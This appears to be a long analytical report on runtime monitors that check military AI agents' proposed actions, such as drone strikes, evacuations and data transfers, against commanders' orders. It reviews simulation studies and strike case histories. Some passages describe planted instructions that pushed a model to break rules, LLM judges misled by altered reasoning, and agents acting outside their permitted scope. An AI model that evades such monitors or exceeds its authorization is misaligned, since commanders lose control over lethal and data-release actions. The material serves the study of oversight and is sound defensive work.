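*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) also defines separate answers for a rule that later events could still settle and a rule that will stay undefined from the monitor's point of view whatever happens. The drone can wait for cloud over T1 to clear, but if it has no sensor that could supply the missing fact, waiting is pointless and the monitor should ask a person at once.

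The start-up rule also needs a time limit to suit a weapon. Once the function has run, the original rule stays satisfied, so a picture taken at 02:10 would still justify a strike at 05:50. A1 avoids this with its ten-minute limit. Bauer and colleagues show how to build monitors for timed rules too, though the construction is more complicated.

### Six proposed actions

Each action in the table is a separate case, so the drone has not carried out any of the others. The drone has fresh imagery for every strike on T1, and the monitor has the latest version of the order. The harm-based check flags any destructive action.

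| Proposed action | Verdict | Deciding clause | Harm-based check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy T1 at 03:00, strike point 610 m from N1 | Authorised | All clauses true under A1 | Flags it |
| Destroy T2 at 03:00 | Not authorised | Effect: A2 permits only jamming | Flags it |
| Send imagery of T1 to an unapproved partner at 03:10 | Not authorised | Recipient: A3 names only the intelligence cell | Passes it |
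| Destroy T1 at 04:45 | Not authorised | In force: version 2 withdrew A1 | Flags it |
| Destroy T1's generator at 03:20, strike point 420 m from N1 | Not authorised | Prohibition P1 | Flags it |
| Fire at 03:40 on an unlisted vehicle said to show hostile intent | Undetermined | A4: nothing confirms that the threat is real | Flags it |

The harm-based check again flags the authorised strike and misses the leak. The attacks on T1 at 03:00 and 04:45 could use the same bomb and aim point, so a monitor would need the order to distinguish them.

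The strike on the generator passes the first half of the formula, since the generator is part of T1 and the time and place are right. It fails only because of P1. If the monitor reports that clause to the planning software, as the ethical governor does, the drone could propose a different aim point at the same site.

The vehicle is two kilometres from the clinic, so P1 does not apply. A1, A2 and A3 do not cover it. The drone has reported a threat, which makes the first condition of A4 true, but the monitor has no independent evidence for the second. True AND unknown gives unknown, so the question goes to the duty officer, who must judge hostile intent.

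The monitor must not accept the drone's report as proof of a threat, because an agent could then authorise its own fire by describing any target as hostile. With A4 written as above, a false report about T2 would at most bring the duty officer into the decision.

### An amendment that does not arrive

The fourth verdict in the table depends on the monitor having version 2. Suppose the commander signs it at 04:30, and everyone at headquarters knows that A1 is no longer valid, but the message never reaches the drone. The drone carries its monitor on board. At 04:45 it proposes destroying T1, and the monitor checks the proposal against version 1:

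- A1 is in force until 06:00.
- The target, effect, place and time match.
- The commander had the power to issue A1.
- The imagery is four minutes old.
- The strike point is 610 metres from N1.

The formula works correctly but uses an old order, so the verdict is "authorised" and the drone destroys a site that the commander had decided to spare.

A better formula would not help, because the drone observes the same silence after 04:30 whether or not the commander withdrew A1. In general, as Bollig describes, an observer can detect a hidden fault only if runs with the fault eventually look different from runs without it.

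Headquarters can create such a difference by sending a short message every five minutes that states the current version of the order. If the messages stop, the monitor's copy may be out of date. Suppose the monitor accepts messages up to five minutes old and the last one arrived at 04:29. At 04:45 that message is 16 minutes old, so the "in force" clause is unknown and the verdict changes from "authorised" to "undetermined".

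These messages need protection too. OASIS recommends proof that each message is fresh and safeguards on the message sequence so that the receiver can detect a deletion. Without proof of freshness, an enemy could record the message "version 1 is current" at 04:29 and replay it at 04:44. Encryption does not prevent this, because the enemy can resend the message without understanding it. An enemy might replay the message if it wanted the brigade to commit an embarrassing strike, though probably not if it wanted to protect T1.

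Even with protected messages, a drone that received its last one at 04:29 could still get the verdict "authorised" at 04:32, two minutes after the withdrawal. More frequent messages shorten this delay, but they use more radio time and make the drone easier to locate.

Saving verdicts can cause the same problem. Suppose that at 04:25 the monitor approves a release planned for 04:35, and version 2 of the order arrives at 04:31. If the weapon relies on the saved verdict, the amendment has no effect. Saltzer and Schroeder advise checking authority at every access and being sceptical of proposals to gain speed by remembering the results of earlier checks. The monitor should therefore repeat the check immediately before release.

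Their paper also discusses an owner who withdraws permission to use a file while somebody is using it. Letting the user finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting off access at once may badly disrupt the user's work. If a guided bomb were already in the air at 04:30 and could be diverted, the commander would have to decide whether the crew should do so.

In a later audit, the strike at 04:45 counts as unauthorised because version 2 was in force. The log should record which version the monitor used, so that investigators can see that the message failed and that the agent stayed within the order it held.

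### Refusing or continuing without a link

An "undetermined" verdict normally goes to a person, but a broken link may leave the drone unable to reach one. XACML separates the program that decides from the program that enforces the decision. On the drone, the enforcer would be the weapon-control software. A "deny-biased" enforcer refuses unless the answer is Permit, while a "permit-biased" one proceeds unless the answer is Deny. OASIS allows either kind to seek another decision first, but leaves the behaviour of its basic enforcer undefined when the answer is Indeterminate. The 2026 draft does the same. A force that bought a standard component without specifying this behaviour might therefore leave a programmer to decide whether the drone proceeds.

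The better choice depends on something the drone does not know, namely what the commander did during the silence.

| Commander's decision | Drone refuses | Drone continues |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew A1 | T1 survives, as the commander wanted | The drone destroys T1 against the order |
| Kept A1 | The brigade loses an authorised strike | The drone destroys T1 as ordered |

A commander can compare the two errors before launch. Let *q* be the chance that somebody withdraws the authorization during a loss of contact, *W* the cost of a strike after withdrawal, and *M* the cost of missing an authorised strike. Refusing is better if

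*qW* > (1 − *q*)*M*.

If a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a missed one, the drone should refuse whenever *q* exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. If commanders withdraw only one authorization in 100 during such gaps, refusing makes sense only if a wrong strike is more than 99 times as bad. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the calculation shows that always refusing makes sense only if wrong strikes are far worse than missed ones. The chance of withdrawal also grows as the silence lengthens, so the right choice at 04:35 may be wrong at 05:45.

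Each permission could have its own setting. For T1, the drone should probably refuse, because it cannot undo the destruction. It might continue jamming T2 for a while, since it can stop at any moment. It should hold any file for an unconfirmed recipient until the link returns, which usually only causes a delay. This last choice follows the American "fail secure" control reproduced in Tenable's *FAIL SECURE*, which requires that a failed gateway or firewall not allow an unauthorised release of information.

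Self-defence under A4 is the hardest setting to choose, because refusing could lead to deaths on the ground and continuing would leave the drone to judge the threat alone. The commander should choose the setting before the drone takes off.

The monitor's location also matters. If the link fails, an on-board monitor can keep checking actions against its last copy of the order, and would still reject the destruction of T2 or a strike 420 metres from the clinic. If the monitor is at headquarters, the weapon-control software stops receiving verdicts. A deny-biased drone could then do nothing that needs approval, while a permit-biased one would have no check on its actions.

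### False alarms in 1,000 actions

The six actions were chosen to illustrate different clauses, so they don't show how many alarms a staff would face. Suppose that agents propose 1,000 actions during an operation. The numbers in this example are invented and assume that violations are rare.

| | Destructive | Harmless-looking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 600 | 390 | 990 |
| Unauthorised | 6 | 4 | 10 |

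A harm-based check that flags everything destructive raises 606 alarms. Six of them, about 1%, are correct, and the check misses the four violations that look harmless. If an officer spends two minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes more than 20 hours.

Now suppose an authorization check catches all ten violations but wrongly rejects 1% of the 990 authorized actions. That adds about ten false alarms, so about half of the roughly 20 alarms are correct. The same officer could review them all in 40 minutes.

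Raising the harm-based check's threshold would not close the gap. If it flagged only the more destructive half of the strikes, and the unauthorised strikes looked no worse than the others, it would raise 303 alarms, of which three would be correct. Still only 1% of alarms would be correct, and the check would now miss seven violations. A higher threshold improves that proportion only if unauthorised strikes tend to be more destructive than authorised ones.

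The authorization check's result depends heavily on its assumptions, as the following variations show.

| Check | Alarms or referrals | Share that are violations | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything destructive | 606 | 1% | 4 |
| Authorization check, 1% wrong rejections | About 20 | 50% | 0 |
| The same, with 5% wrong rejections | About 60 | 17% | 0 |
| 1% wrong rejections, and three violations missed because amendments arrived late | About 17 | 41% | 3 |
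| 1% wrong rejections, and 5% of authorised actions "undetermined" | About 69 | 14% | 0 |

In the last row, "undetermined" results add about 50 referrals to the original 20, and only one referral in seven is then a violation. Better sensors or more complete records might save officers more time than further reducing wrong rejections.

In general, if *v* is the share of actions that are violations, *c* the share of violations the check catches, and *f* the share of authorised actions it wrongly rejects, the share of alarms that are right is

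*vc* / (*vc* + *f*(1 − *v*)).

With *v* = 0.01, *c* = 1 and *f* = 0.01, this gives 50%. If better agents cut violations to one in 1,000, only 9% of the same check's alarms would be correct. The total would fall to about 11 alarms, ten of them false.

False alarms take up the officer's time and can also delay ordered strikes. If wrong rejections are spread evenly, six of the 9.9 would be strikes the commander had ordered, and some of those targets might move before anyone reviewed the rejections. But the errors may not be spread evenly. If a clerk mistyped the boundary of area K so that T1 fell outside it, the monitor would reject every strike on T1 until somebody corrected the map.

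## Simulation experiments with authorization monitors

The worked example assumed its error rates, but two papers from 2026 measured how well monitors for military agents work in simulation. One tests a program that checks each action against encoded rules, and the other tests a language model that reads written rules and judges the agent's plans. The agents direct aircraft and robots and work with medical records, but they do not choose targets, so the results are more useful for comparing ways of checking than for predicting how a monitor would handle strikes.

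### A violation spread over four actions

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, simulated an agent that organises medical evacuations. It chooses landing zones, requests clearance for flights and handles casualty records. Under one of its rules, an aircraft that displays the protective medical marking may carry nothing outside its medical function. In their main example, the agent takes four steps:

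1. It requests the marking for an aircraft.
2. It plans a route across the forward line, where friendly-held airspace ends.
3. It amends the load manifest. The cargo field still reads "cargo", but the free-text description now mentions ammunition.
4. It sends the aircraft across the line.

Each step is acceptable on its own, but together they misuse the protective emblem. To refuse the crossing, a monitor needs a record that the aircraft received the marking, data showing that it is leaving friendly airspace, and the description in the manifest. Whether the misuse is perfidy depends on intent, which a monitor cannot establish, so this one bases its refusal only on observable facts.

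A per-call check examines each action on its own, so it would allow all four steps. A whole-sequence check tests each new action against a record of what has already happened. The worked example's clause for required earlier steps is a simple check of this kind. Researchers are building similar checks for civilian agents. *AgentLTL* (2026) scores the order of an agent's tool calls, and the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) can reject a call if the agent has not authenticated the user first.

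Ordering errors are fairly common in civilian tasks. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, sorted 1,702 tool calls that their monitor stopped while language models handled simulated customer-service requests. In 411 of these calls, or 24%, a required earlier step was missing or out of order. Typically, the agent had acted before authenticating the customer or looking up the record to be changed. The share depends on the rules, however, since 164 of the 411 calls broke only rules stricter than the benchmark's own policy.

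### Splitting a rule into three parts

Kekatos and colleagues divide each rule into spatial, temporal and textual parts, though a rule may not need all three. The spatial part covers where an aircraft may land and where data may go. The temporal part covers the order of events and any time limits. The textual part covers the meaning of free text, such as whether a manifest describes ammunition.

All three parts use the same record of events. Trusted software between the agent and its tools logs every call, result and observation, including the time, the actor, the tool and its inputs, so the monitor does not rely on the agent's account of its own actions. When one call changes several facts at once, the software gives them all the same timestamp, because recording them one after another would distort the time limits without producing any visible error.

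The textual part runs first because the spatial and temporal parts need its results. Many of their rules protect only records that identify casualties, so these rules cannot be applied until the textual part has found those records.

The temporal rules use metric first-order temporal logic. "First-order" means that a rule can refer to particular people and things, so an approval to share one casualty's record with one partner does not cover a different casualty. "Metric" means that a rule can include time limits. In the simulation, a launch needs a clearance and a launch authority that are each no more than six hours old, and an aircraft for an urgent casualty must launch within an hour of the casualty report. These limits are adjustable settings and do not come from validated doctrine.

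Such logics express rules with a few operators that refer to earlier entries in the record. LeanGuard has three, called "previous", "once" and "since". "Once" is true if a matching event happened earlier, and "since" is true if a condition has held continuously from such an event until now. For the strike on site 14, a drafter could use them to require that the drone has recorded imagery of the radar at least *once* in the past ten minutes and that nobody has shown signs of surrender *since* then.

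The choice of logic affects which violations a monitor can find. Kekatos and colleagues ran their temporal rules on MonPoly, an existing monitoring program that supports time limits, and it found violations at the same six of 32 points as their own monitor. They also tried DejaVu, another existing program, in a version without time limits. It found five of the six violations but missed a launch that had all the approvals and came too late for an urgent casualty.

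All these rules concern the past or the present. The framework cannot express a duty that the agent still has to fulfil, such as getting a casualty to a surgeon. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for civilian agents with a monitor that tracks open duties and does not let an agent declare a task finished while one remains. For example, an agent that checks the distance for a business trip cannot stop before booking the trip. This could help catch an agent that quietly fails to carry out its orders, which an ordinary authorization check would miss. Using it with weapons would need care, because a monitor that treated the strike on site 14 as an open duty would push the drone to attack even if the colonel had only permitted the strike.

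### Why containing a record needs a spatial monitor

The spatial part uses a network of points and connections. Some points are physical, such as landing zones and enemy threats, and the connections between them have lengths in kilometres. Other points are computers, each belonging to a group, such as the medical service or a partner force, within which data may move freely. A connection between computers has length 0 within a group and length 1 between groups. These connections also have a direction, because a channel may carry records only one way.

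A single search for routes can then answer questions about both terrain and data. In one example, landing zones must be at least four kilometres from a threat. A zone three kilometres away fails, but one 2.5 kilometres away passes because the only route between it and the threat runs through terrain that shields it. A simple distance check would have rejected the safer zone too.

The rule that keeps casualty records inside approved groups is harder to express in the temporal logic. A formula can test whether a direct channel connects two computers, and a longer formula can test for a route through one or two intermediate computers. But containment requires that no route of any length leads to an unapproved group. Any given formula can only follow a fixed number of steps, so a larger network could contain a route too long for it to check.

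For a small network that never changes, a drafter could list every possible route. The list becomes outdated as soon as somebody opens a new channel during the mission, and a record may escape through that channel. A drafter could instead set a maximum number of computers and write a formula that reads the current channels, which works until the network outgrows the maximum. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that temporal logics with recursion can express the rule directly, and they do not claim that every monitor needs three parts.

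The problem could arise if the drone sends its imagery of site 14 to the brigade's intelligence cell, as ordered, but somebody has set the cell's server to forward new files to a partner. A monitor that checks only the recipient would allow the transfer. A monitor that searches the network would find the route to the partner and could block the transfer until somebody closed the route or approved the partner. By contrast, to keep a drone inside a named area, a monitor only has to compare the drone's position with a boundary.

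### Four verdicts and a trial run

Each part returns one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. The combined verdict is the worst of the three parts' verdicts. "Presumably" means that the verdict rests on a heuristic, in this case a search for words on a fixed list. This differs from "undetermined", which means that a fact is missing.

Under the default setting, the monitor refuses only definite violations and refers presumed ones to an operator. Under the cautious setting, it refuses both.

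A missing fact can stop a prohibition from applying, as with XACML's default setting. If an object has no recorded location, any statement about its location counts as false. This is suitable for a record that does not exist yet, but not for an ambulance whose position nobody has reported.

Some rules should apply only in certain places. Medical aircraft may lawfully cross the forward line, so a monitor that treated every crossing as a violation would stop lawful flights. The framework instead applies its cargo rule only when an aircraft crosses the line. Adding such a condition to a rule can only remove refusals. The log records the condition that triggered the rule and the parts that detected a violation, so an operator can see why the monitor refused.

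Before allowing a call, the monitor tries it on a copy of the simulated world. If the agent proposes opening a channel to a partner, the monitor opens it in the copy, detects that a casualty record could now reach the partner, and undoes the change. The channel in the main simulation stays closed. The monitor can therefore block the step that would make a violation possible, before any record has moved.

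The method suits software better than weapons, because a copy of a network can show exactly which computers a new channel connects, while a simulated battlefield can only predict where a bomb's fragments will go and who is standing there. Those predictions are no more accurate than the sensor data and weapon models behind them.

### Results on designed and generated cases

Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine violating and nine legitimate sequences for medical evacuation, and nine of each for a supply agent that plans convoys and manages their paperwork. The medical evacuation and supply sets gave identical results.

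| Check | Violations that succeed | Legitimate sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | 0% |
| Any one part alone | 78% | 0% |
| Spatial and temporal | 56% | 0% |
| Temporal and textual | 44% | 0% |
| Spatial and textual | 33% | 0% |
| All three, default setting | 11% | 0% |
| All three, cautious setting | 0% | 0% |
| Per-call baseline | 67% | 33% |

The researchers built each supply case as a counterpart of a medical one, so the identical results do not double the evidence. A result of zero in nine cases is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0% to 29.9%.

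The 11% under the default setting is a single case, in which only the keyword search identified a record as protected. The monitor referred that action to an operator. The table counts it as a successful violation, although an attentive operator might have stopped it.

The single parts did badly partly because two of them, the spatial and temporal parts, lacked information that the textual part normally supplies. When the researchers gave both parts correct labels for the initial records, the success rate fell from 56% to 33%. The remaining violations depended on unlabelled text, such as a new summary that still identified patients. In a smaller set of civilian data-protection cases, the same two parts with correct labels stopped every violation, so a force with well-labelled data and little free text might not need a textual monitor.

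The per-call baseline blocks any release or deletion of a casualty record, along with some preparatory steps. Because it has no access to earlier approvals, it blocked a third of the legitimate sequences and let through two thirds of the violations. The baseline is rather crude. Kekatos and colleagues wrote it themselves in the style of an existing system, and they did not compare their monitor with other published monitors that record earlier actions.

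To cover more than nine cases, the experiment used 400 variations for each domain, generated from seven types of mission. The variations changed details such as distances, the timing of approvals and the available channels, and added harmless actions. The full check missed no violations (95% interval 0% to 1.8%) and refused no legitimate sequences (0% to 2.0%). Individual parts of the check, used alone, missed 71.4% to 85.4% of the violations, and the best pair missed 27.7%. The intervals imply that roughly half of the 400 cases were violations and half were legitimate.

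The upper limit of 2.0% still allows many false alarms. If that rate applied to single actions and one action in 100 were a violation, about one alarm in three would be correct under the formula from the worked example, even if the monitor caught every violation.

The generated cases also exposed a mistake in an early version of the monitor, which refused all 33 legitimate missions of one type. Two rules looked up the same approval under different names, so one of them never found it. The nine hand-written violations could not reveal this because the relevant one contained no approval.

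The monitor was fast enough, taking an average of about five microseconds per event on a desktop processor. This figure excludes the time a language model needs to plan.

### What agents do after a refusal

A monitor that prevents violations could still make the mission fail. Kekatos and colleagues therefore ran 400 further episodes in which a simple scripted planner tried to deliver an urgent casualty's record as part of an evacuation. The planner chose the fastest facility, and its script did not include the rules on sharing records. After a refusal, it used the monitor's explanation to try another facility if the location was wrong or request an approval if one was missing.

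Without the monitor, the planner delivered the record in every episode but broke a rule in 77.0% of them (95% interval 72.6% to 80.9%). With the monitor, violations fell to 0% (0% to 1.0%) and deliveries to 85.0% (81.2% to 88.2%).

The monitor refused at least one call in 308 episodes. The planner then made a permitted delivery in 248 of them, or 80.5%, and stopped without making one in the other 60. In all 60, no compliant delivery was possible because the planner could not reach any facility allowed to receive the record. These 60 episodes account for the whole drop from 100% to 85%. Enforcement added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning.

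The size of the drop depends on how often a permitted facility was out of reach, which the researchers chose. This happened in 79 of the 400 episodes, but a real force might face the problem much more or less often. Its commander might also prefer to change the rule, since a hospital that receives a casualty without a record may give worse treatment. The researchers counted a refusal as correct whenever the rule required it, and did not measure whether the rule was a good one.

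The 80.5% recovery rate may also be optimistic, because the researchers programmed the planner to respond sensibly to each kind of refusal. Language models seem less reliable at this. In the LeanGuard tests, models later met the missing requirement and completed the action for 5.5% of refusals when the monitor gave no reason, and 9.1% when it gave one. These rates are not directly comparable with the planner's, since they count actions instead of episodes and many of the refused actions should never have gone ahead. But they suggest that an explanation alone often does not lead a model to a permitted alternative.

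Kekatos and colleagues also ran a small test with a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, as the planner, with 12 episodes per condition. When the researchers planted an instruction to break the rules, the model reached a prohibited state in six episodes without the monitor and in none with it. The 95% intervals for these rates are 25.4% to 74.6% and 0% to 24.2%. When there was no planted instruction, the model reached a prohibited state in one episode without the monitor and in none with it.

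The monitor also interfered with ordinary work. It refused an average of 4.6 calls per episode without a planted instruction and 2.4 per episode with one. The model could plan around these refusals, so they are less serious than blocking a whole mission. But if every refusal went to an officer, a few dozen such missions would produce more than 100 interruptions.

### Limits of the evacuation experiments

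The main weakness is that the same people wrote the rules, the violations and the monitor. Kekatos and colleagues admit that tests designed this way overstate the system's performance. The 400 generated cases reduce the role of chance, but they vary the same seven types of mission, so their narrow intervals do not account for kinds of violation that the team did not think of.

The textual part is especially weak because an agent or an attacker could avoid the listed words by paraphrasing. The experiments therefore show that some violations are visible only in text, but not that this monitor would recognise them in real manifests. The researchers suggest replacing the word list with a classifier that has a known error rate, which the rest of the framework could use without changes.

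The model also has only three billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. A more capable model might follow the rules better or be better at finding ways around them. Even for this model, 12 episodes per condition are too few to support firm conclusions.

No agent in these experiments selected a target or released a weapon. The monitor had accurate data about its simulated world, while a monitor for strikes would often have to decide whether a blurred object is a radar. The guarantee also holds only if every tool call passes through the check and someone other than the agent gives every approval.

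### A language model as the judge at a checkpoint

In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) left the rules in ordinary English. Their agent directs drones, a ground vehicle and a robot at a simulated checkpoint with four gates. The agent has ten rules of engagement, ten rules on workflow and ten on what each kind of machine can do.

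When a command arrives, a search program selects the three rules whose wording is closest to the command's. A language model receives these rules and the machines' current positions, then writes a plan. A judge model decides whether the plan complies with the rules, and later whether the machines did what the plan required.

The researchers gave four small models the same ten commands, which ranged from moving a drone to handling unknown vehicles at two gates. One command was designed to conflict with the rules, which require at least one machine at each gate at all times. It ordered every machine to the east gate. The table gives the share of missions that the judge counted as successful.

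| Type of command | Gemma 2B | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Unknown vehicle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Restoring coverage | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Several events at once | 100% | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Conflict with the rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Most of these percentages are based on very few commands. They are consistent with each command being run once, with four commands about several events, two each for basic control and restoring coverage, and one each for the other types. If so, the last row shows how each model handled a single order that conflicted with the rules.

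The search can leave out rules that matter. For an unknown vehicle at the west gate, it selected rules on inspecting vehicles, identifying the occupants and protecting restricted zones, but not the rule against lethal force without confirmed hostile intent or the rule to keep monitoring when intent is unclear. A judge that receives only the selected rules could miss a breach of either. Similar wording is a poor test of relevance because a rule can apply to a command that shares no words with it. All thirty rules are short and would probably fit in the prompt. Ordinary code could also check several of them every time, including the rule on keeping a machine at each gate.

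The judge is the same model as the planner, with different instructions. If the model fails to detect that sending every machine east leaves three gates empty, it may make that mistake both when planning and when judging. A separate model would still make errors, but they would be less likely to coincide with the planner's.

The judge's verdict also defines success in the table, so the scores depend on the judge's leniency as well as the quality of the plans. Gemma 2B, the smallest model, may have been the best planner, the most lenient judge or both. Qwen's zeros could likewise reflect bad plans, a harsh judge or both.

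Solanki and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which requires every action to happen as specified and every rule to hold. Gemma 2B again scored 100%. LLaMA fell from 80% to 70%, so its judge apparently accepted at least one mission that failed the stricter test. The paper gives Gemma 2B an F1 score of 0.95, where 1 would mean that every predicted outcome was correct. This is hard to reconcile with its perfect results on both success measures.

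*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports a larger civilian experiment, in which a judge assessed 2,160 episodes of agents handling airline and retail requests. On a second reading, the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's official score in only 56.2% of episodes. In a sample of 120 episodes, human reviewers confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking against the airline's policy. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on the version, even with access to the policy document. These conversations could end politely, which may have made the outcome look acceptable.

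A stronger judge passed six of the 11. Given the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes. A simple program caught all 11 without using a model, by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred. The program had some advantage over the judge, because it used the benchmark's answer key to determine which tasks called for a change. A military monitor has no answer key, but an encoded authorization can supply similar information by listing the acts the commander has permitted.

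The checkpoint study therefore shows that a small model can run such a system on an ordinary computer, with a mean response time between 4.2 and 6.8 seconds. It provides little evidence that the judge would stop a violation. To test that, an independent program, or people who had not seen the judge's verdicts, would need to score the same missions.

### Testing executable constraints

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They concluded that the public record does not support broad claims about how a whole agentic system will behave, but could support narrower ones if testing methods mature. One such claim is that a system checks high-consequence actions against formal or semi-formal rules before carrying them out. Both simulated monitors are meant to perform this check.

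To test that claim, a force needs rules precise enough that each case has a correct answer. Richard and colleagues observe that a mission goal in ordinary language is less specific than a provable property. They recommend applying formal checks to a mission's limits, such as which kinds of action need prior approval. A tester can check whether the monitor ever allowed a drone to leave area K, but has no comparable test for whether the drone served the commander's intent.

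The rules themselves still need to be examined even when a monitor is proved to follow them. Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard's decisions match the formal meaning of its rules. However, they had drafted those rules with a language model and corrected them by hand, and the proof does not rule out errors in translating the rules.

Testers also need to know where each authorization ends before they choose test cases. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that proposes two unit reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main force, an hour before that force attacks. A tester who treats both as "reassign a unit" might try only the maintenance case and conclude that the agent handles reassignments safely. The test set should include actions on both sides of every boundary, with at least one that resembles a permitted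 action but lacks approval.

One run of each case is not enough, because the same agent can behave differently on identical inputs. Some methods therefore guarantee compliance with at least a stated probability. To support such a figure, testers would have to run each case many times, and the number of runs needed grows quickly as failures become rarer. If a monitor makes no errors in 100 independent runs, its true error rate could still be about 3%.

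The undated paper *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes testing autonomous weapons on many simulated variants of each mission. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the work. The paper's example reuses the convoy mission from the ethical governor's demonstration. The tests would produce a score that combines the mission's difficulty, the weapon's design and its behaviour in the simulation. A score of zero would mean that the proposed use is illegal, and a score of one would mean that it meets the legal minimum as defined by a military lawyer. The paper reports no results, but its missions involve attacks, unlike those in the evacuation and checkpoint experiments.

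Tests should also measure how much legitimate work a monitor prevents, because a monitor that refuses everything never allows a violation. In a second set of LeanGuard tests, attackers' direct instructions succeeded in 5.9% of cases with the monitor and 57.9% without it. But the agents had no permission to change anything, and their success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom tasks, which rarely required changes, success stayed at about 75%.

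Richard and colleagues want testers to validate any language model used as a judge before anyone relies on its verdicts. They cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Rewording a judge's instructions without changing their meaning can also alter its verdicts. Richard and colleagues consider such judges better suited to exploring results and deciding what to review than to certifying a system.

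Test results also stay valid for only a limited time. In another scenario from Richard and colleagues, a country connects its own system to a coalition's agents, bringing different rules of engagement and approval chains. The certified list of tools and authorities is immediately out of date, even if nobody has changed the monitor. They propose setting conditions under which test evidence expires and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For an authorization monitor, a new tool, a new partner or a new version of the agent's model should each trigger new tests.

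## Case reports of strikes and of AI agents outside their scope

The monitors in the evacuation and checkpoint simulations had accurate data about the small environments being simulated. In real operations, forces have hit an embassy, a hospital and a school, and each time someone relied on wrong information about a building. Whether an authorization check would have stopped these strikes depends largely on when the error entered the process.

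An authorization can be wrong, so that a crew following it destroys something nobody should have attacked. A crew or an AI agent can also depart from a correct authorization. Misidentifying an object can cause either error. If an analyst mistakes an embassy for an arms agency before the commander approves the strike, the mistake becomes part of the order, and comparing the strike with the order will not reveal it. If a crew mistakes a hospital for an enemy position after approval, its aim point no longer matches the order, and the same comparison can detect the error.

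| Case | Intended target or scope | What the crew or agents hit | Main failure | Would a check against the order have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | Yugoslav arms agency | Chinese embassy | Authorization had the wrong coordinates | No, unless it also tested how analysts had found them |
| Kunduz, 2015 | Building held by the Taliban | Hospital | Crew misidentified the building after approval | Probably, if it had the true aim point |
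| Minab, 2026 | Revolutionary Guard facility, according to unnamed US officials | Primary school | Apparently an outdated target record | Probably not, unless it also tested the record's age |
| Anthropic's evaluations, 2026 | Test systems | Three real organisations | Agents acted outside the intended tests | Probably, if the list of permitted systems was correct |
| UK government simulation, 2026 | Simulated systems within the scope | Simulated systems outside it | Agents departed from the scope | Probably, if it covered indirect effects |

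### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. In July, George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told a committee of the House of Representatives that the intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 metres from the embassy.

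The CIA had nominated the target, which was unusual. One of its officers knew the street address of the targeted headquarters but not its coordinates, so he estimated the position from three maps and the numbering of nearby streets. None of the maps marked the headquarters or the embassy's current site. According to Tenet, such methods help soldiers find their way on the ground but are unsuitable for aiming bombs.

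Checking the lists of protected places did not reveal the error, because China had moved its embassy in 1996 and the military and intelligence databases that reviewers used still had the old location. Satellite images of the building showed no flag or other obvious sign of an embassy. One intelligence officer suspected the coordinates were wrong and raised his doubts, but by the time he called the staff in Naples on the night of the strike, the bomber was already on its way.

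The crew bombed the coordinates in the order, so an authorization check would have returned "authorised". A comparison with the no-strike list would have found no conflict. Checking more databases would not have helped, because they had the same outdated address.

A rule about the coordinates themselves might have worked, with a program rejecting them if the method recorded for deriving them was not approved for aiming weapons. The officer would have had to record the method accurately, and somebody would have had to write the rule before the mistake.

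China did not accept the American explanation. In October 1999, The Observer in Britain and Politiken in Denmark reported that NATO had attacked the embassy deliberately because it was relaying Yugoslav military signals. American and British officials denied the report. If the newspapers were right, the check would still have passed the strike, because the people who approved it would have chosen the building on purpose.

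### The hospital in Kunduz

Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran the hospital. General John Campbell, who then commanded US forces in Afghanistan, summarised the American investigation that November, and US Central Command published a redacted report in April 2016.

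Afghan troops had asked for help against Taliban fighters in a building that belonged to the Afghan intelligence service. An American special operations commander authorised the attack but could not see that building or the MSF hospital about 400 metres away. The crew received the correct coordinates for the intelligence service building. The hospital was on the no-strike list, and MSF had given US forces the hospital's coordinates again a few days earlier.

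The gunship had left in a hurry without the no-strike list, and then its data link failed. The crew believed someone had fired a missile at them, so they moved farther from the city, which made the aiming system less accurate. When they entered the coordinates, the system pointed to an open field. They looked for a building that matched the description they had received over the radio and chose the hospital. After the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew trusted the description instead.

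About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. The staff there had the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it.

Of the three cases, this one most strongly supports an automatic check. A program could have compared the reported coordinates with both the no-strike list and the approved coordinates in a fraction of a second. The no-strike check would have had to run at Bagram because the aircraft had no copy of the list, but a monitor on board could still have compared the aim point with the order.

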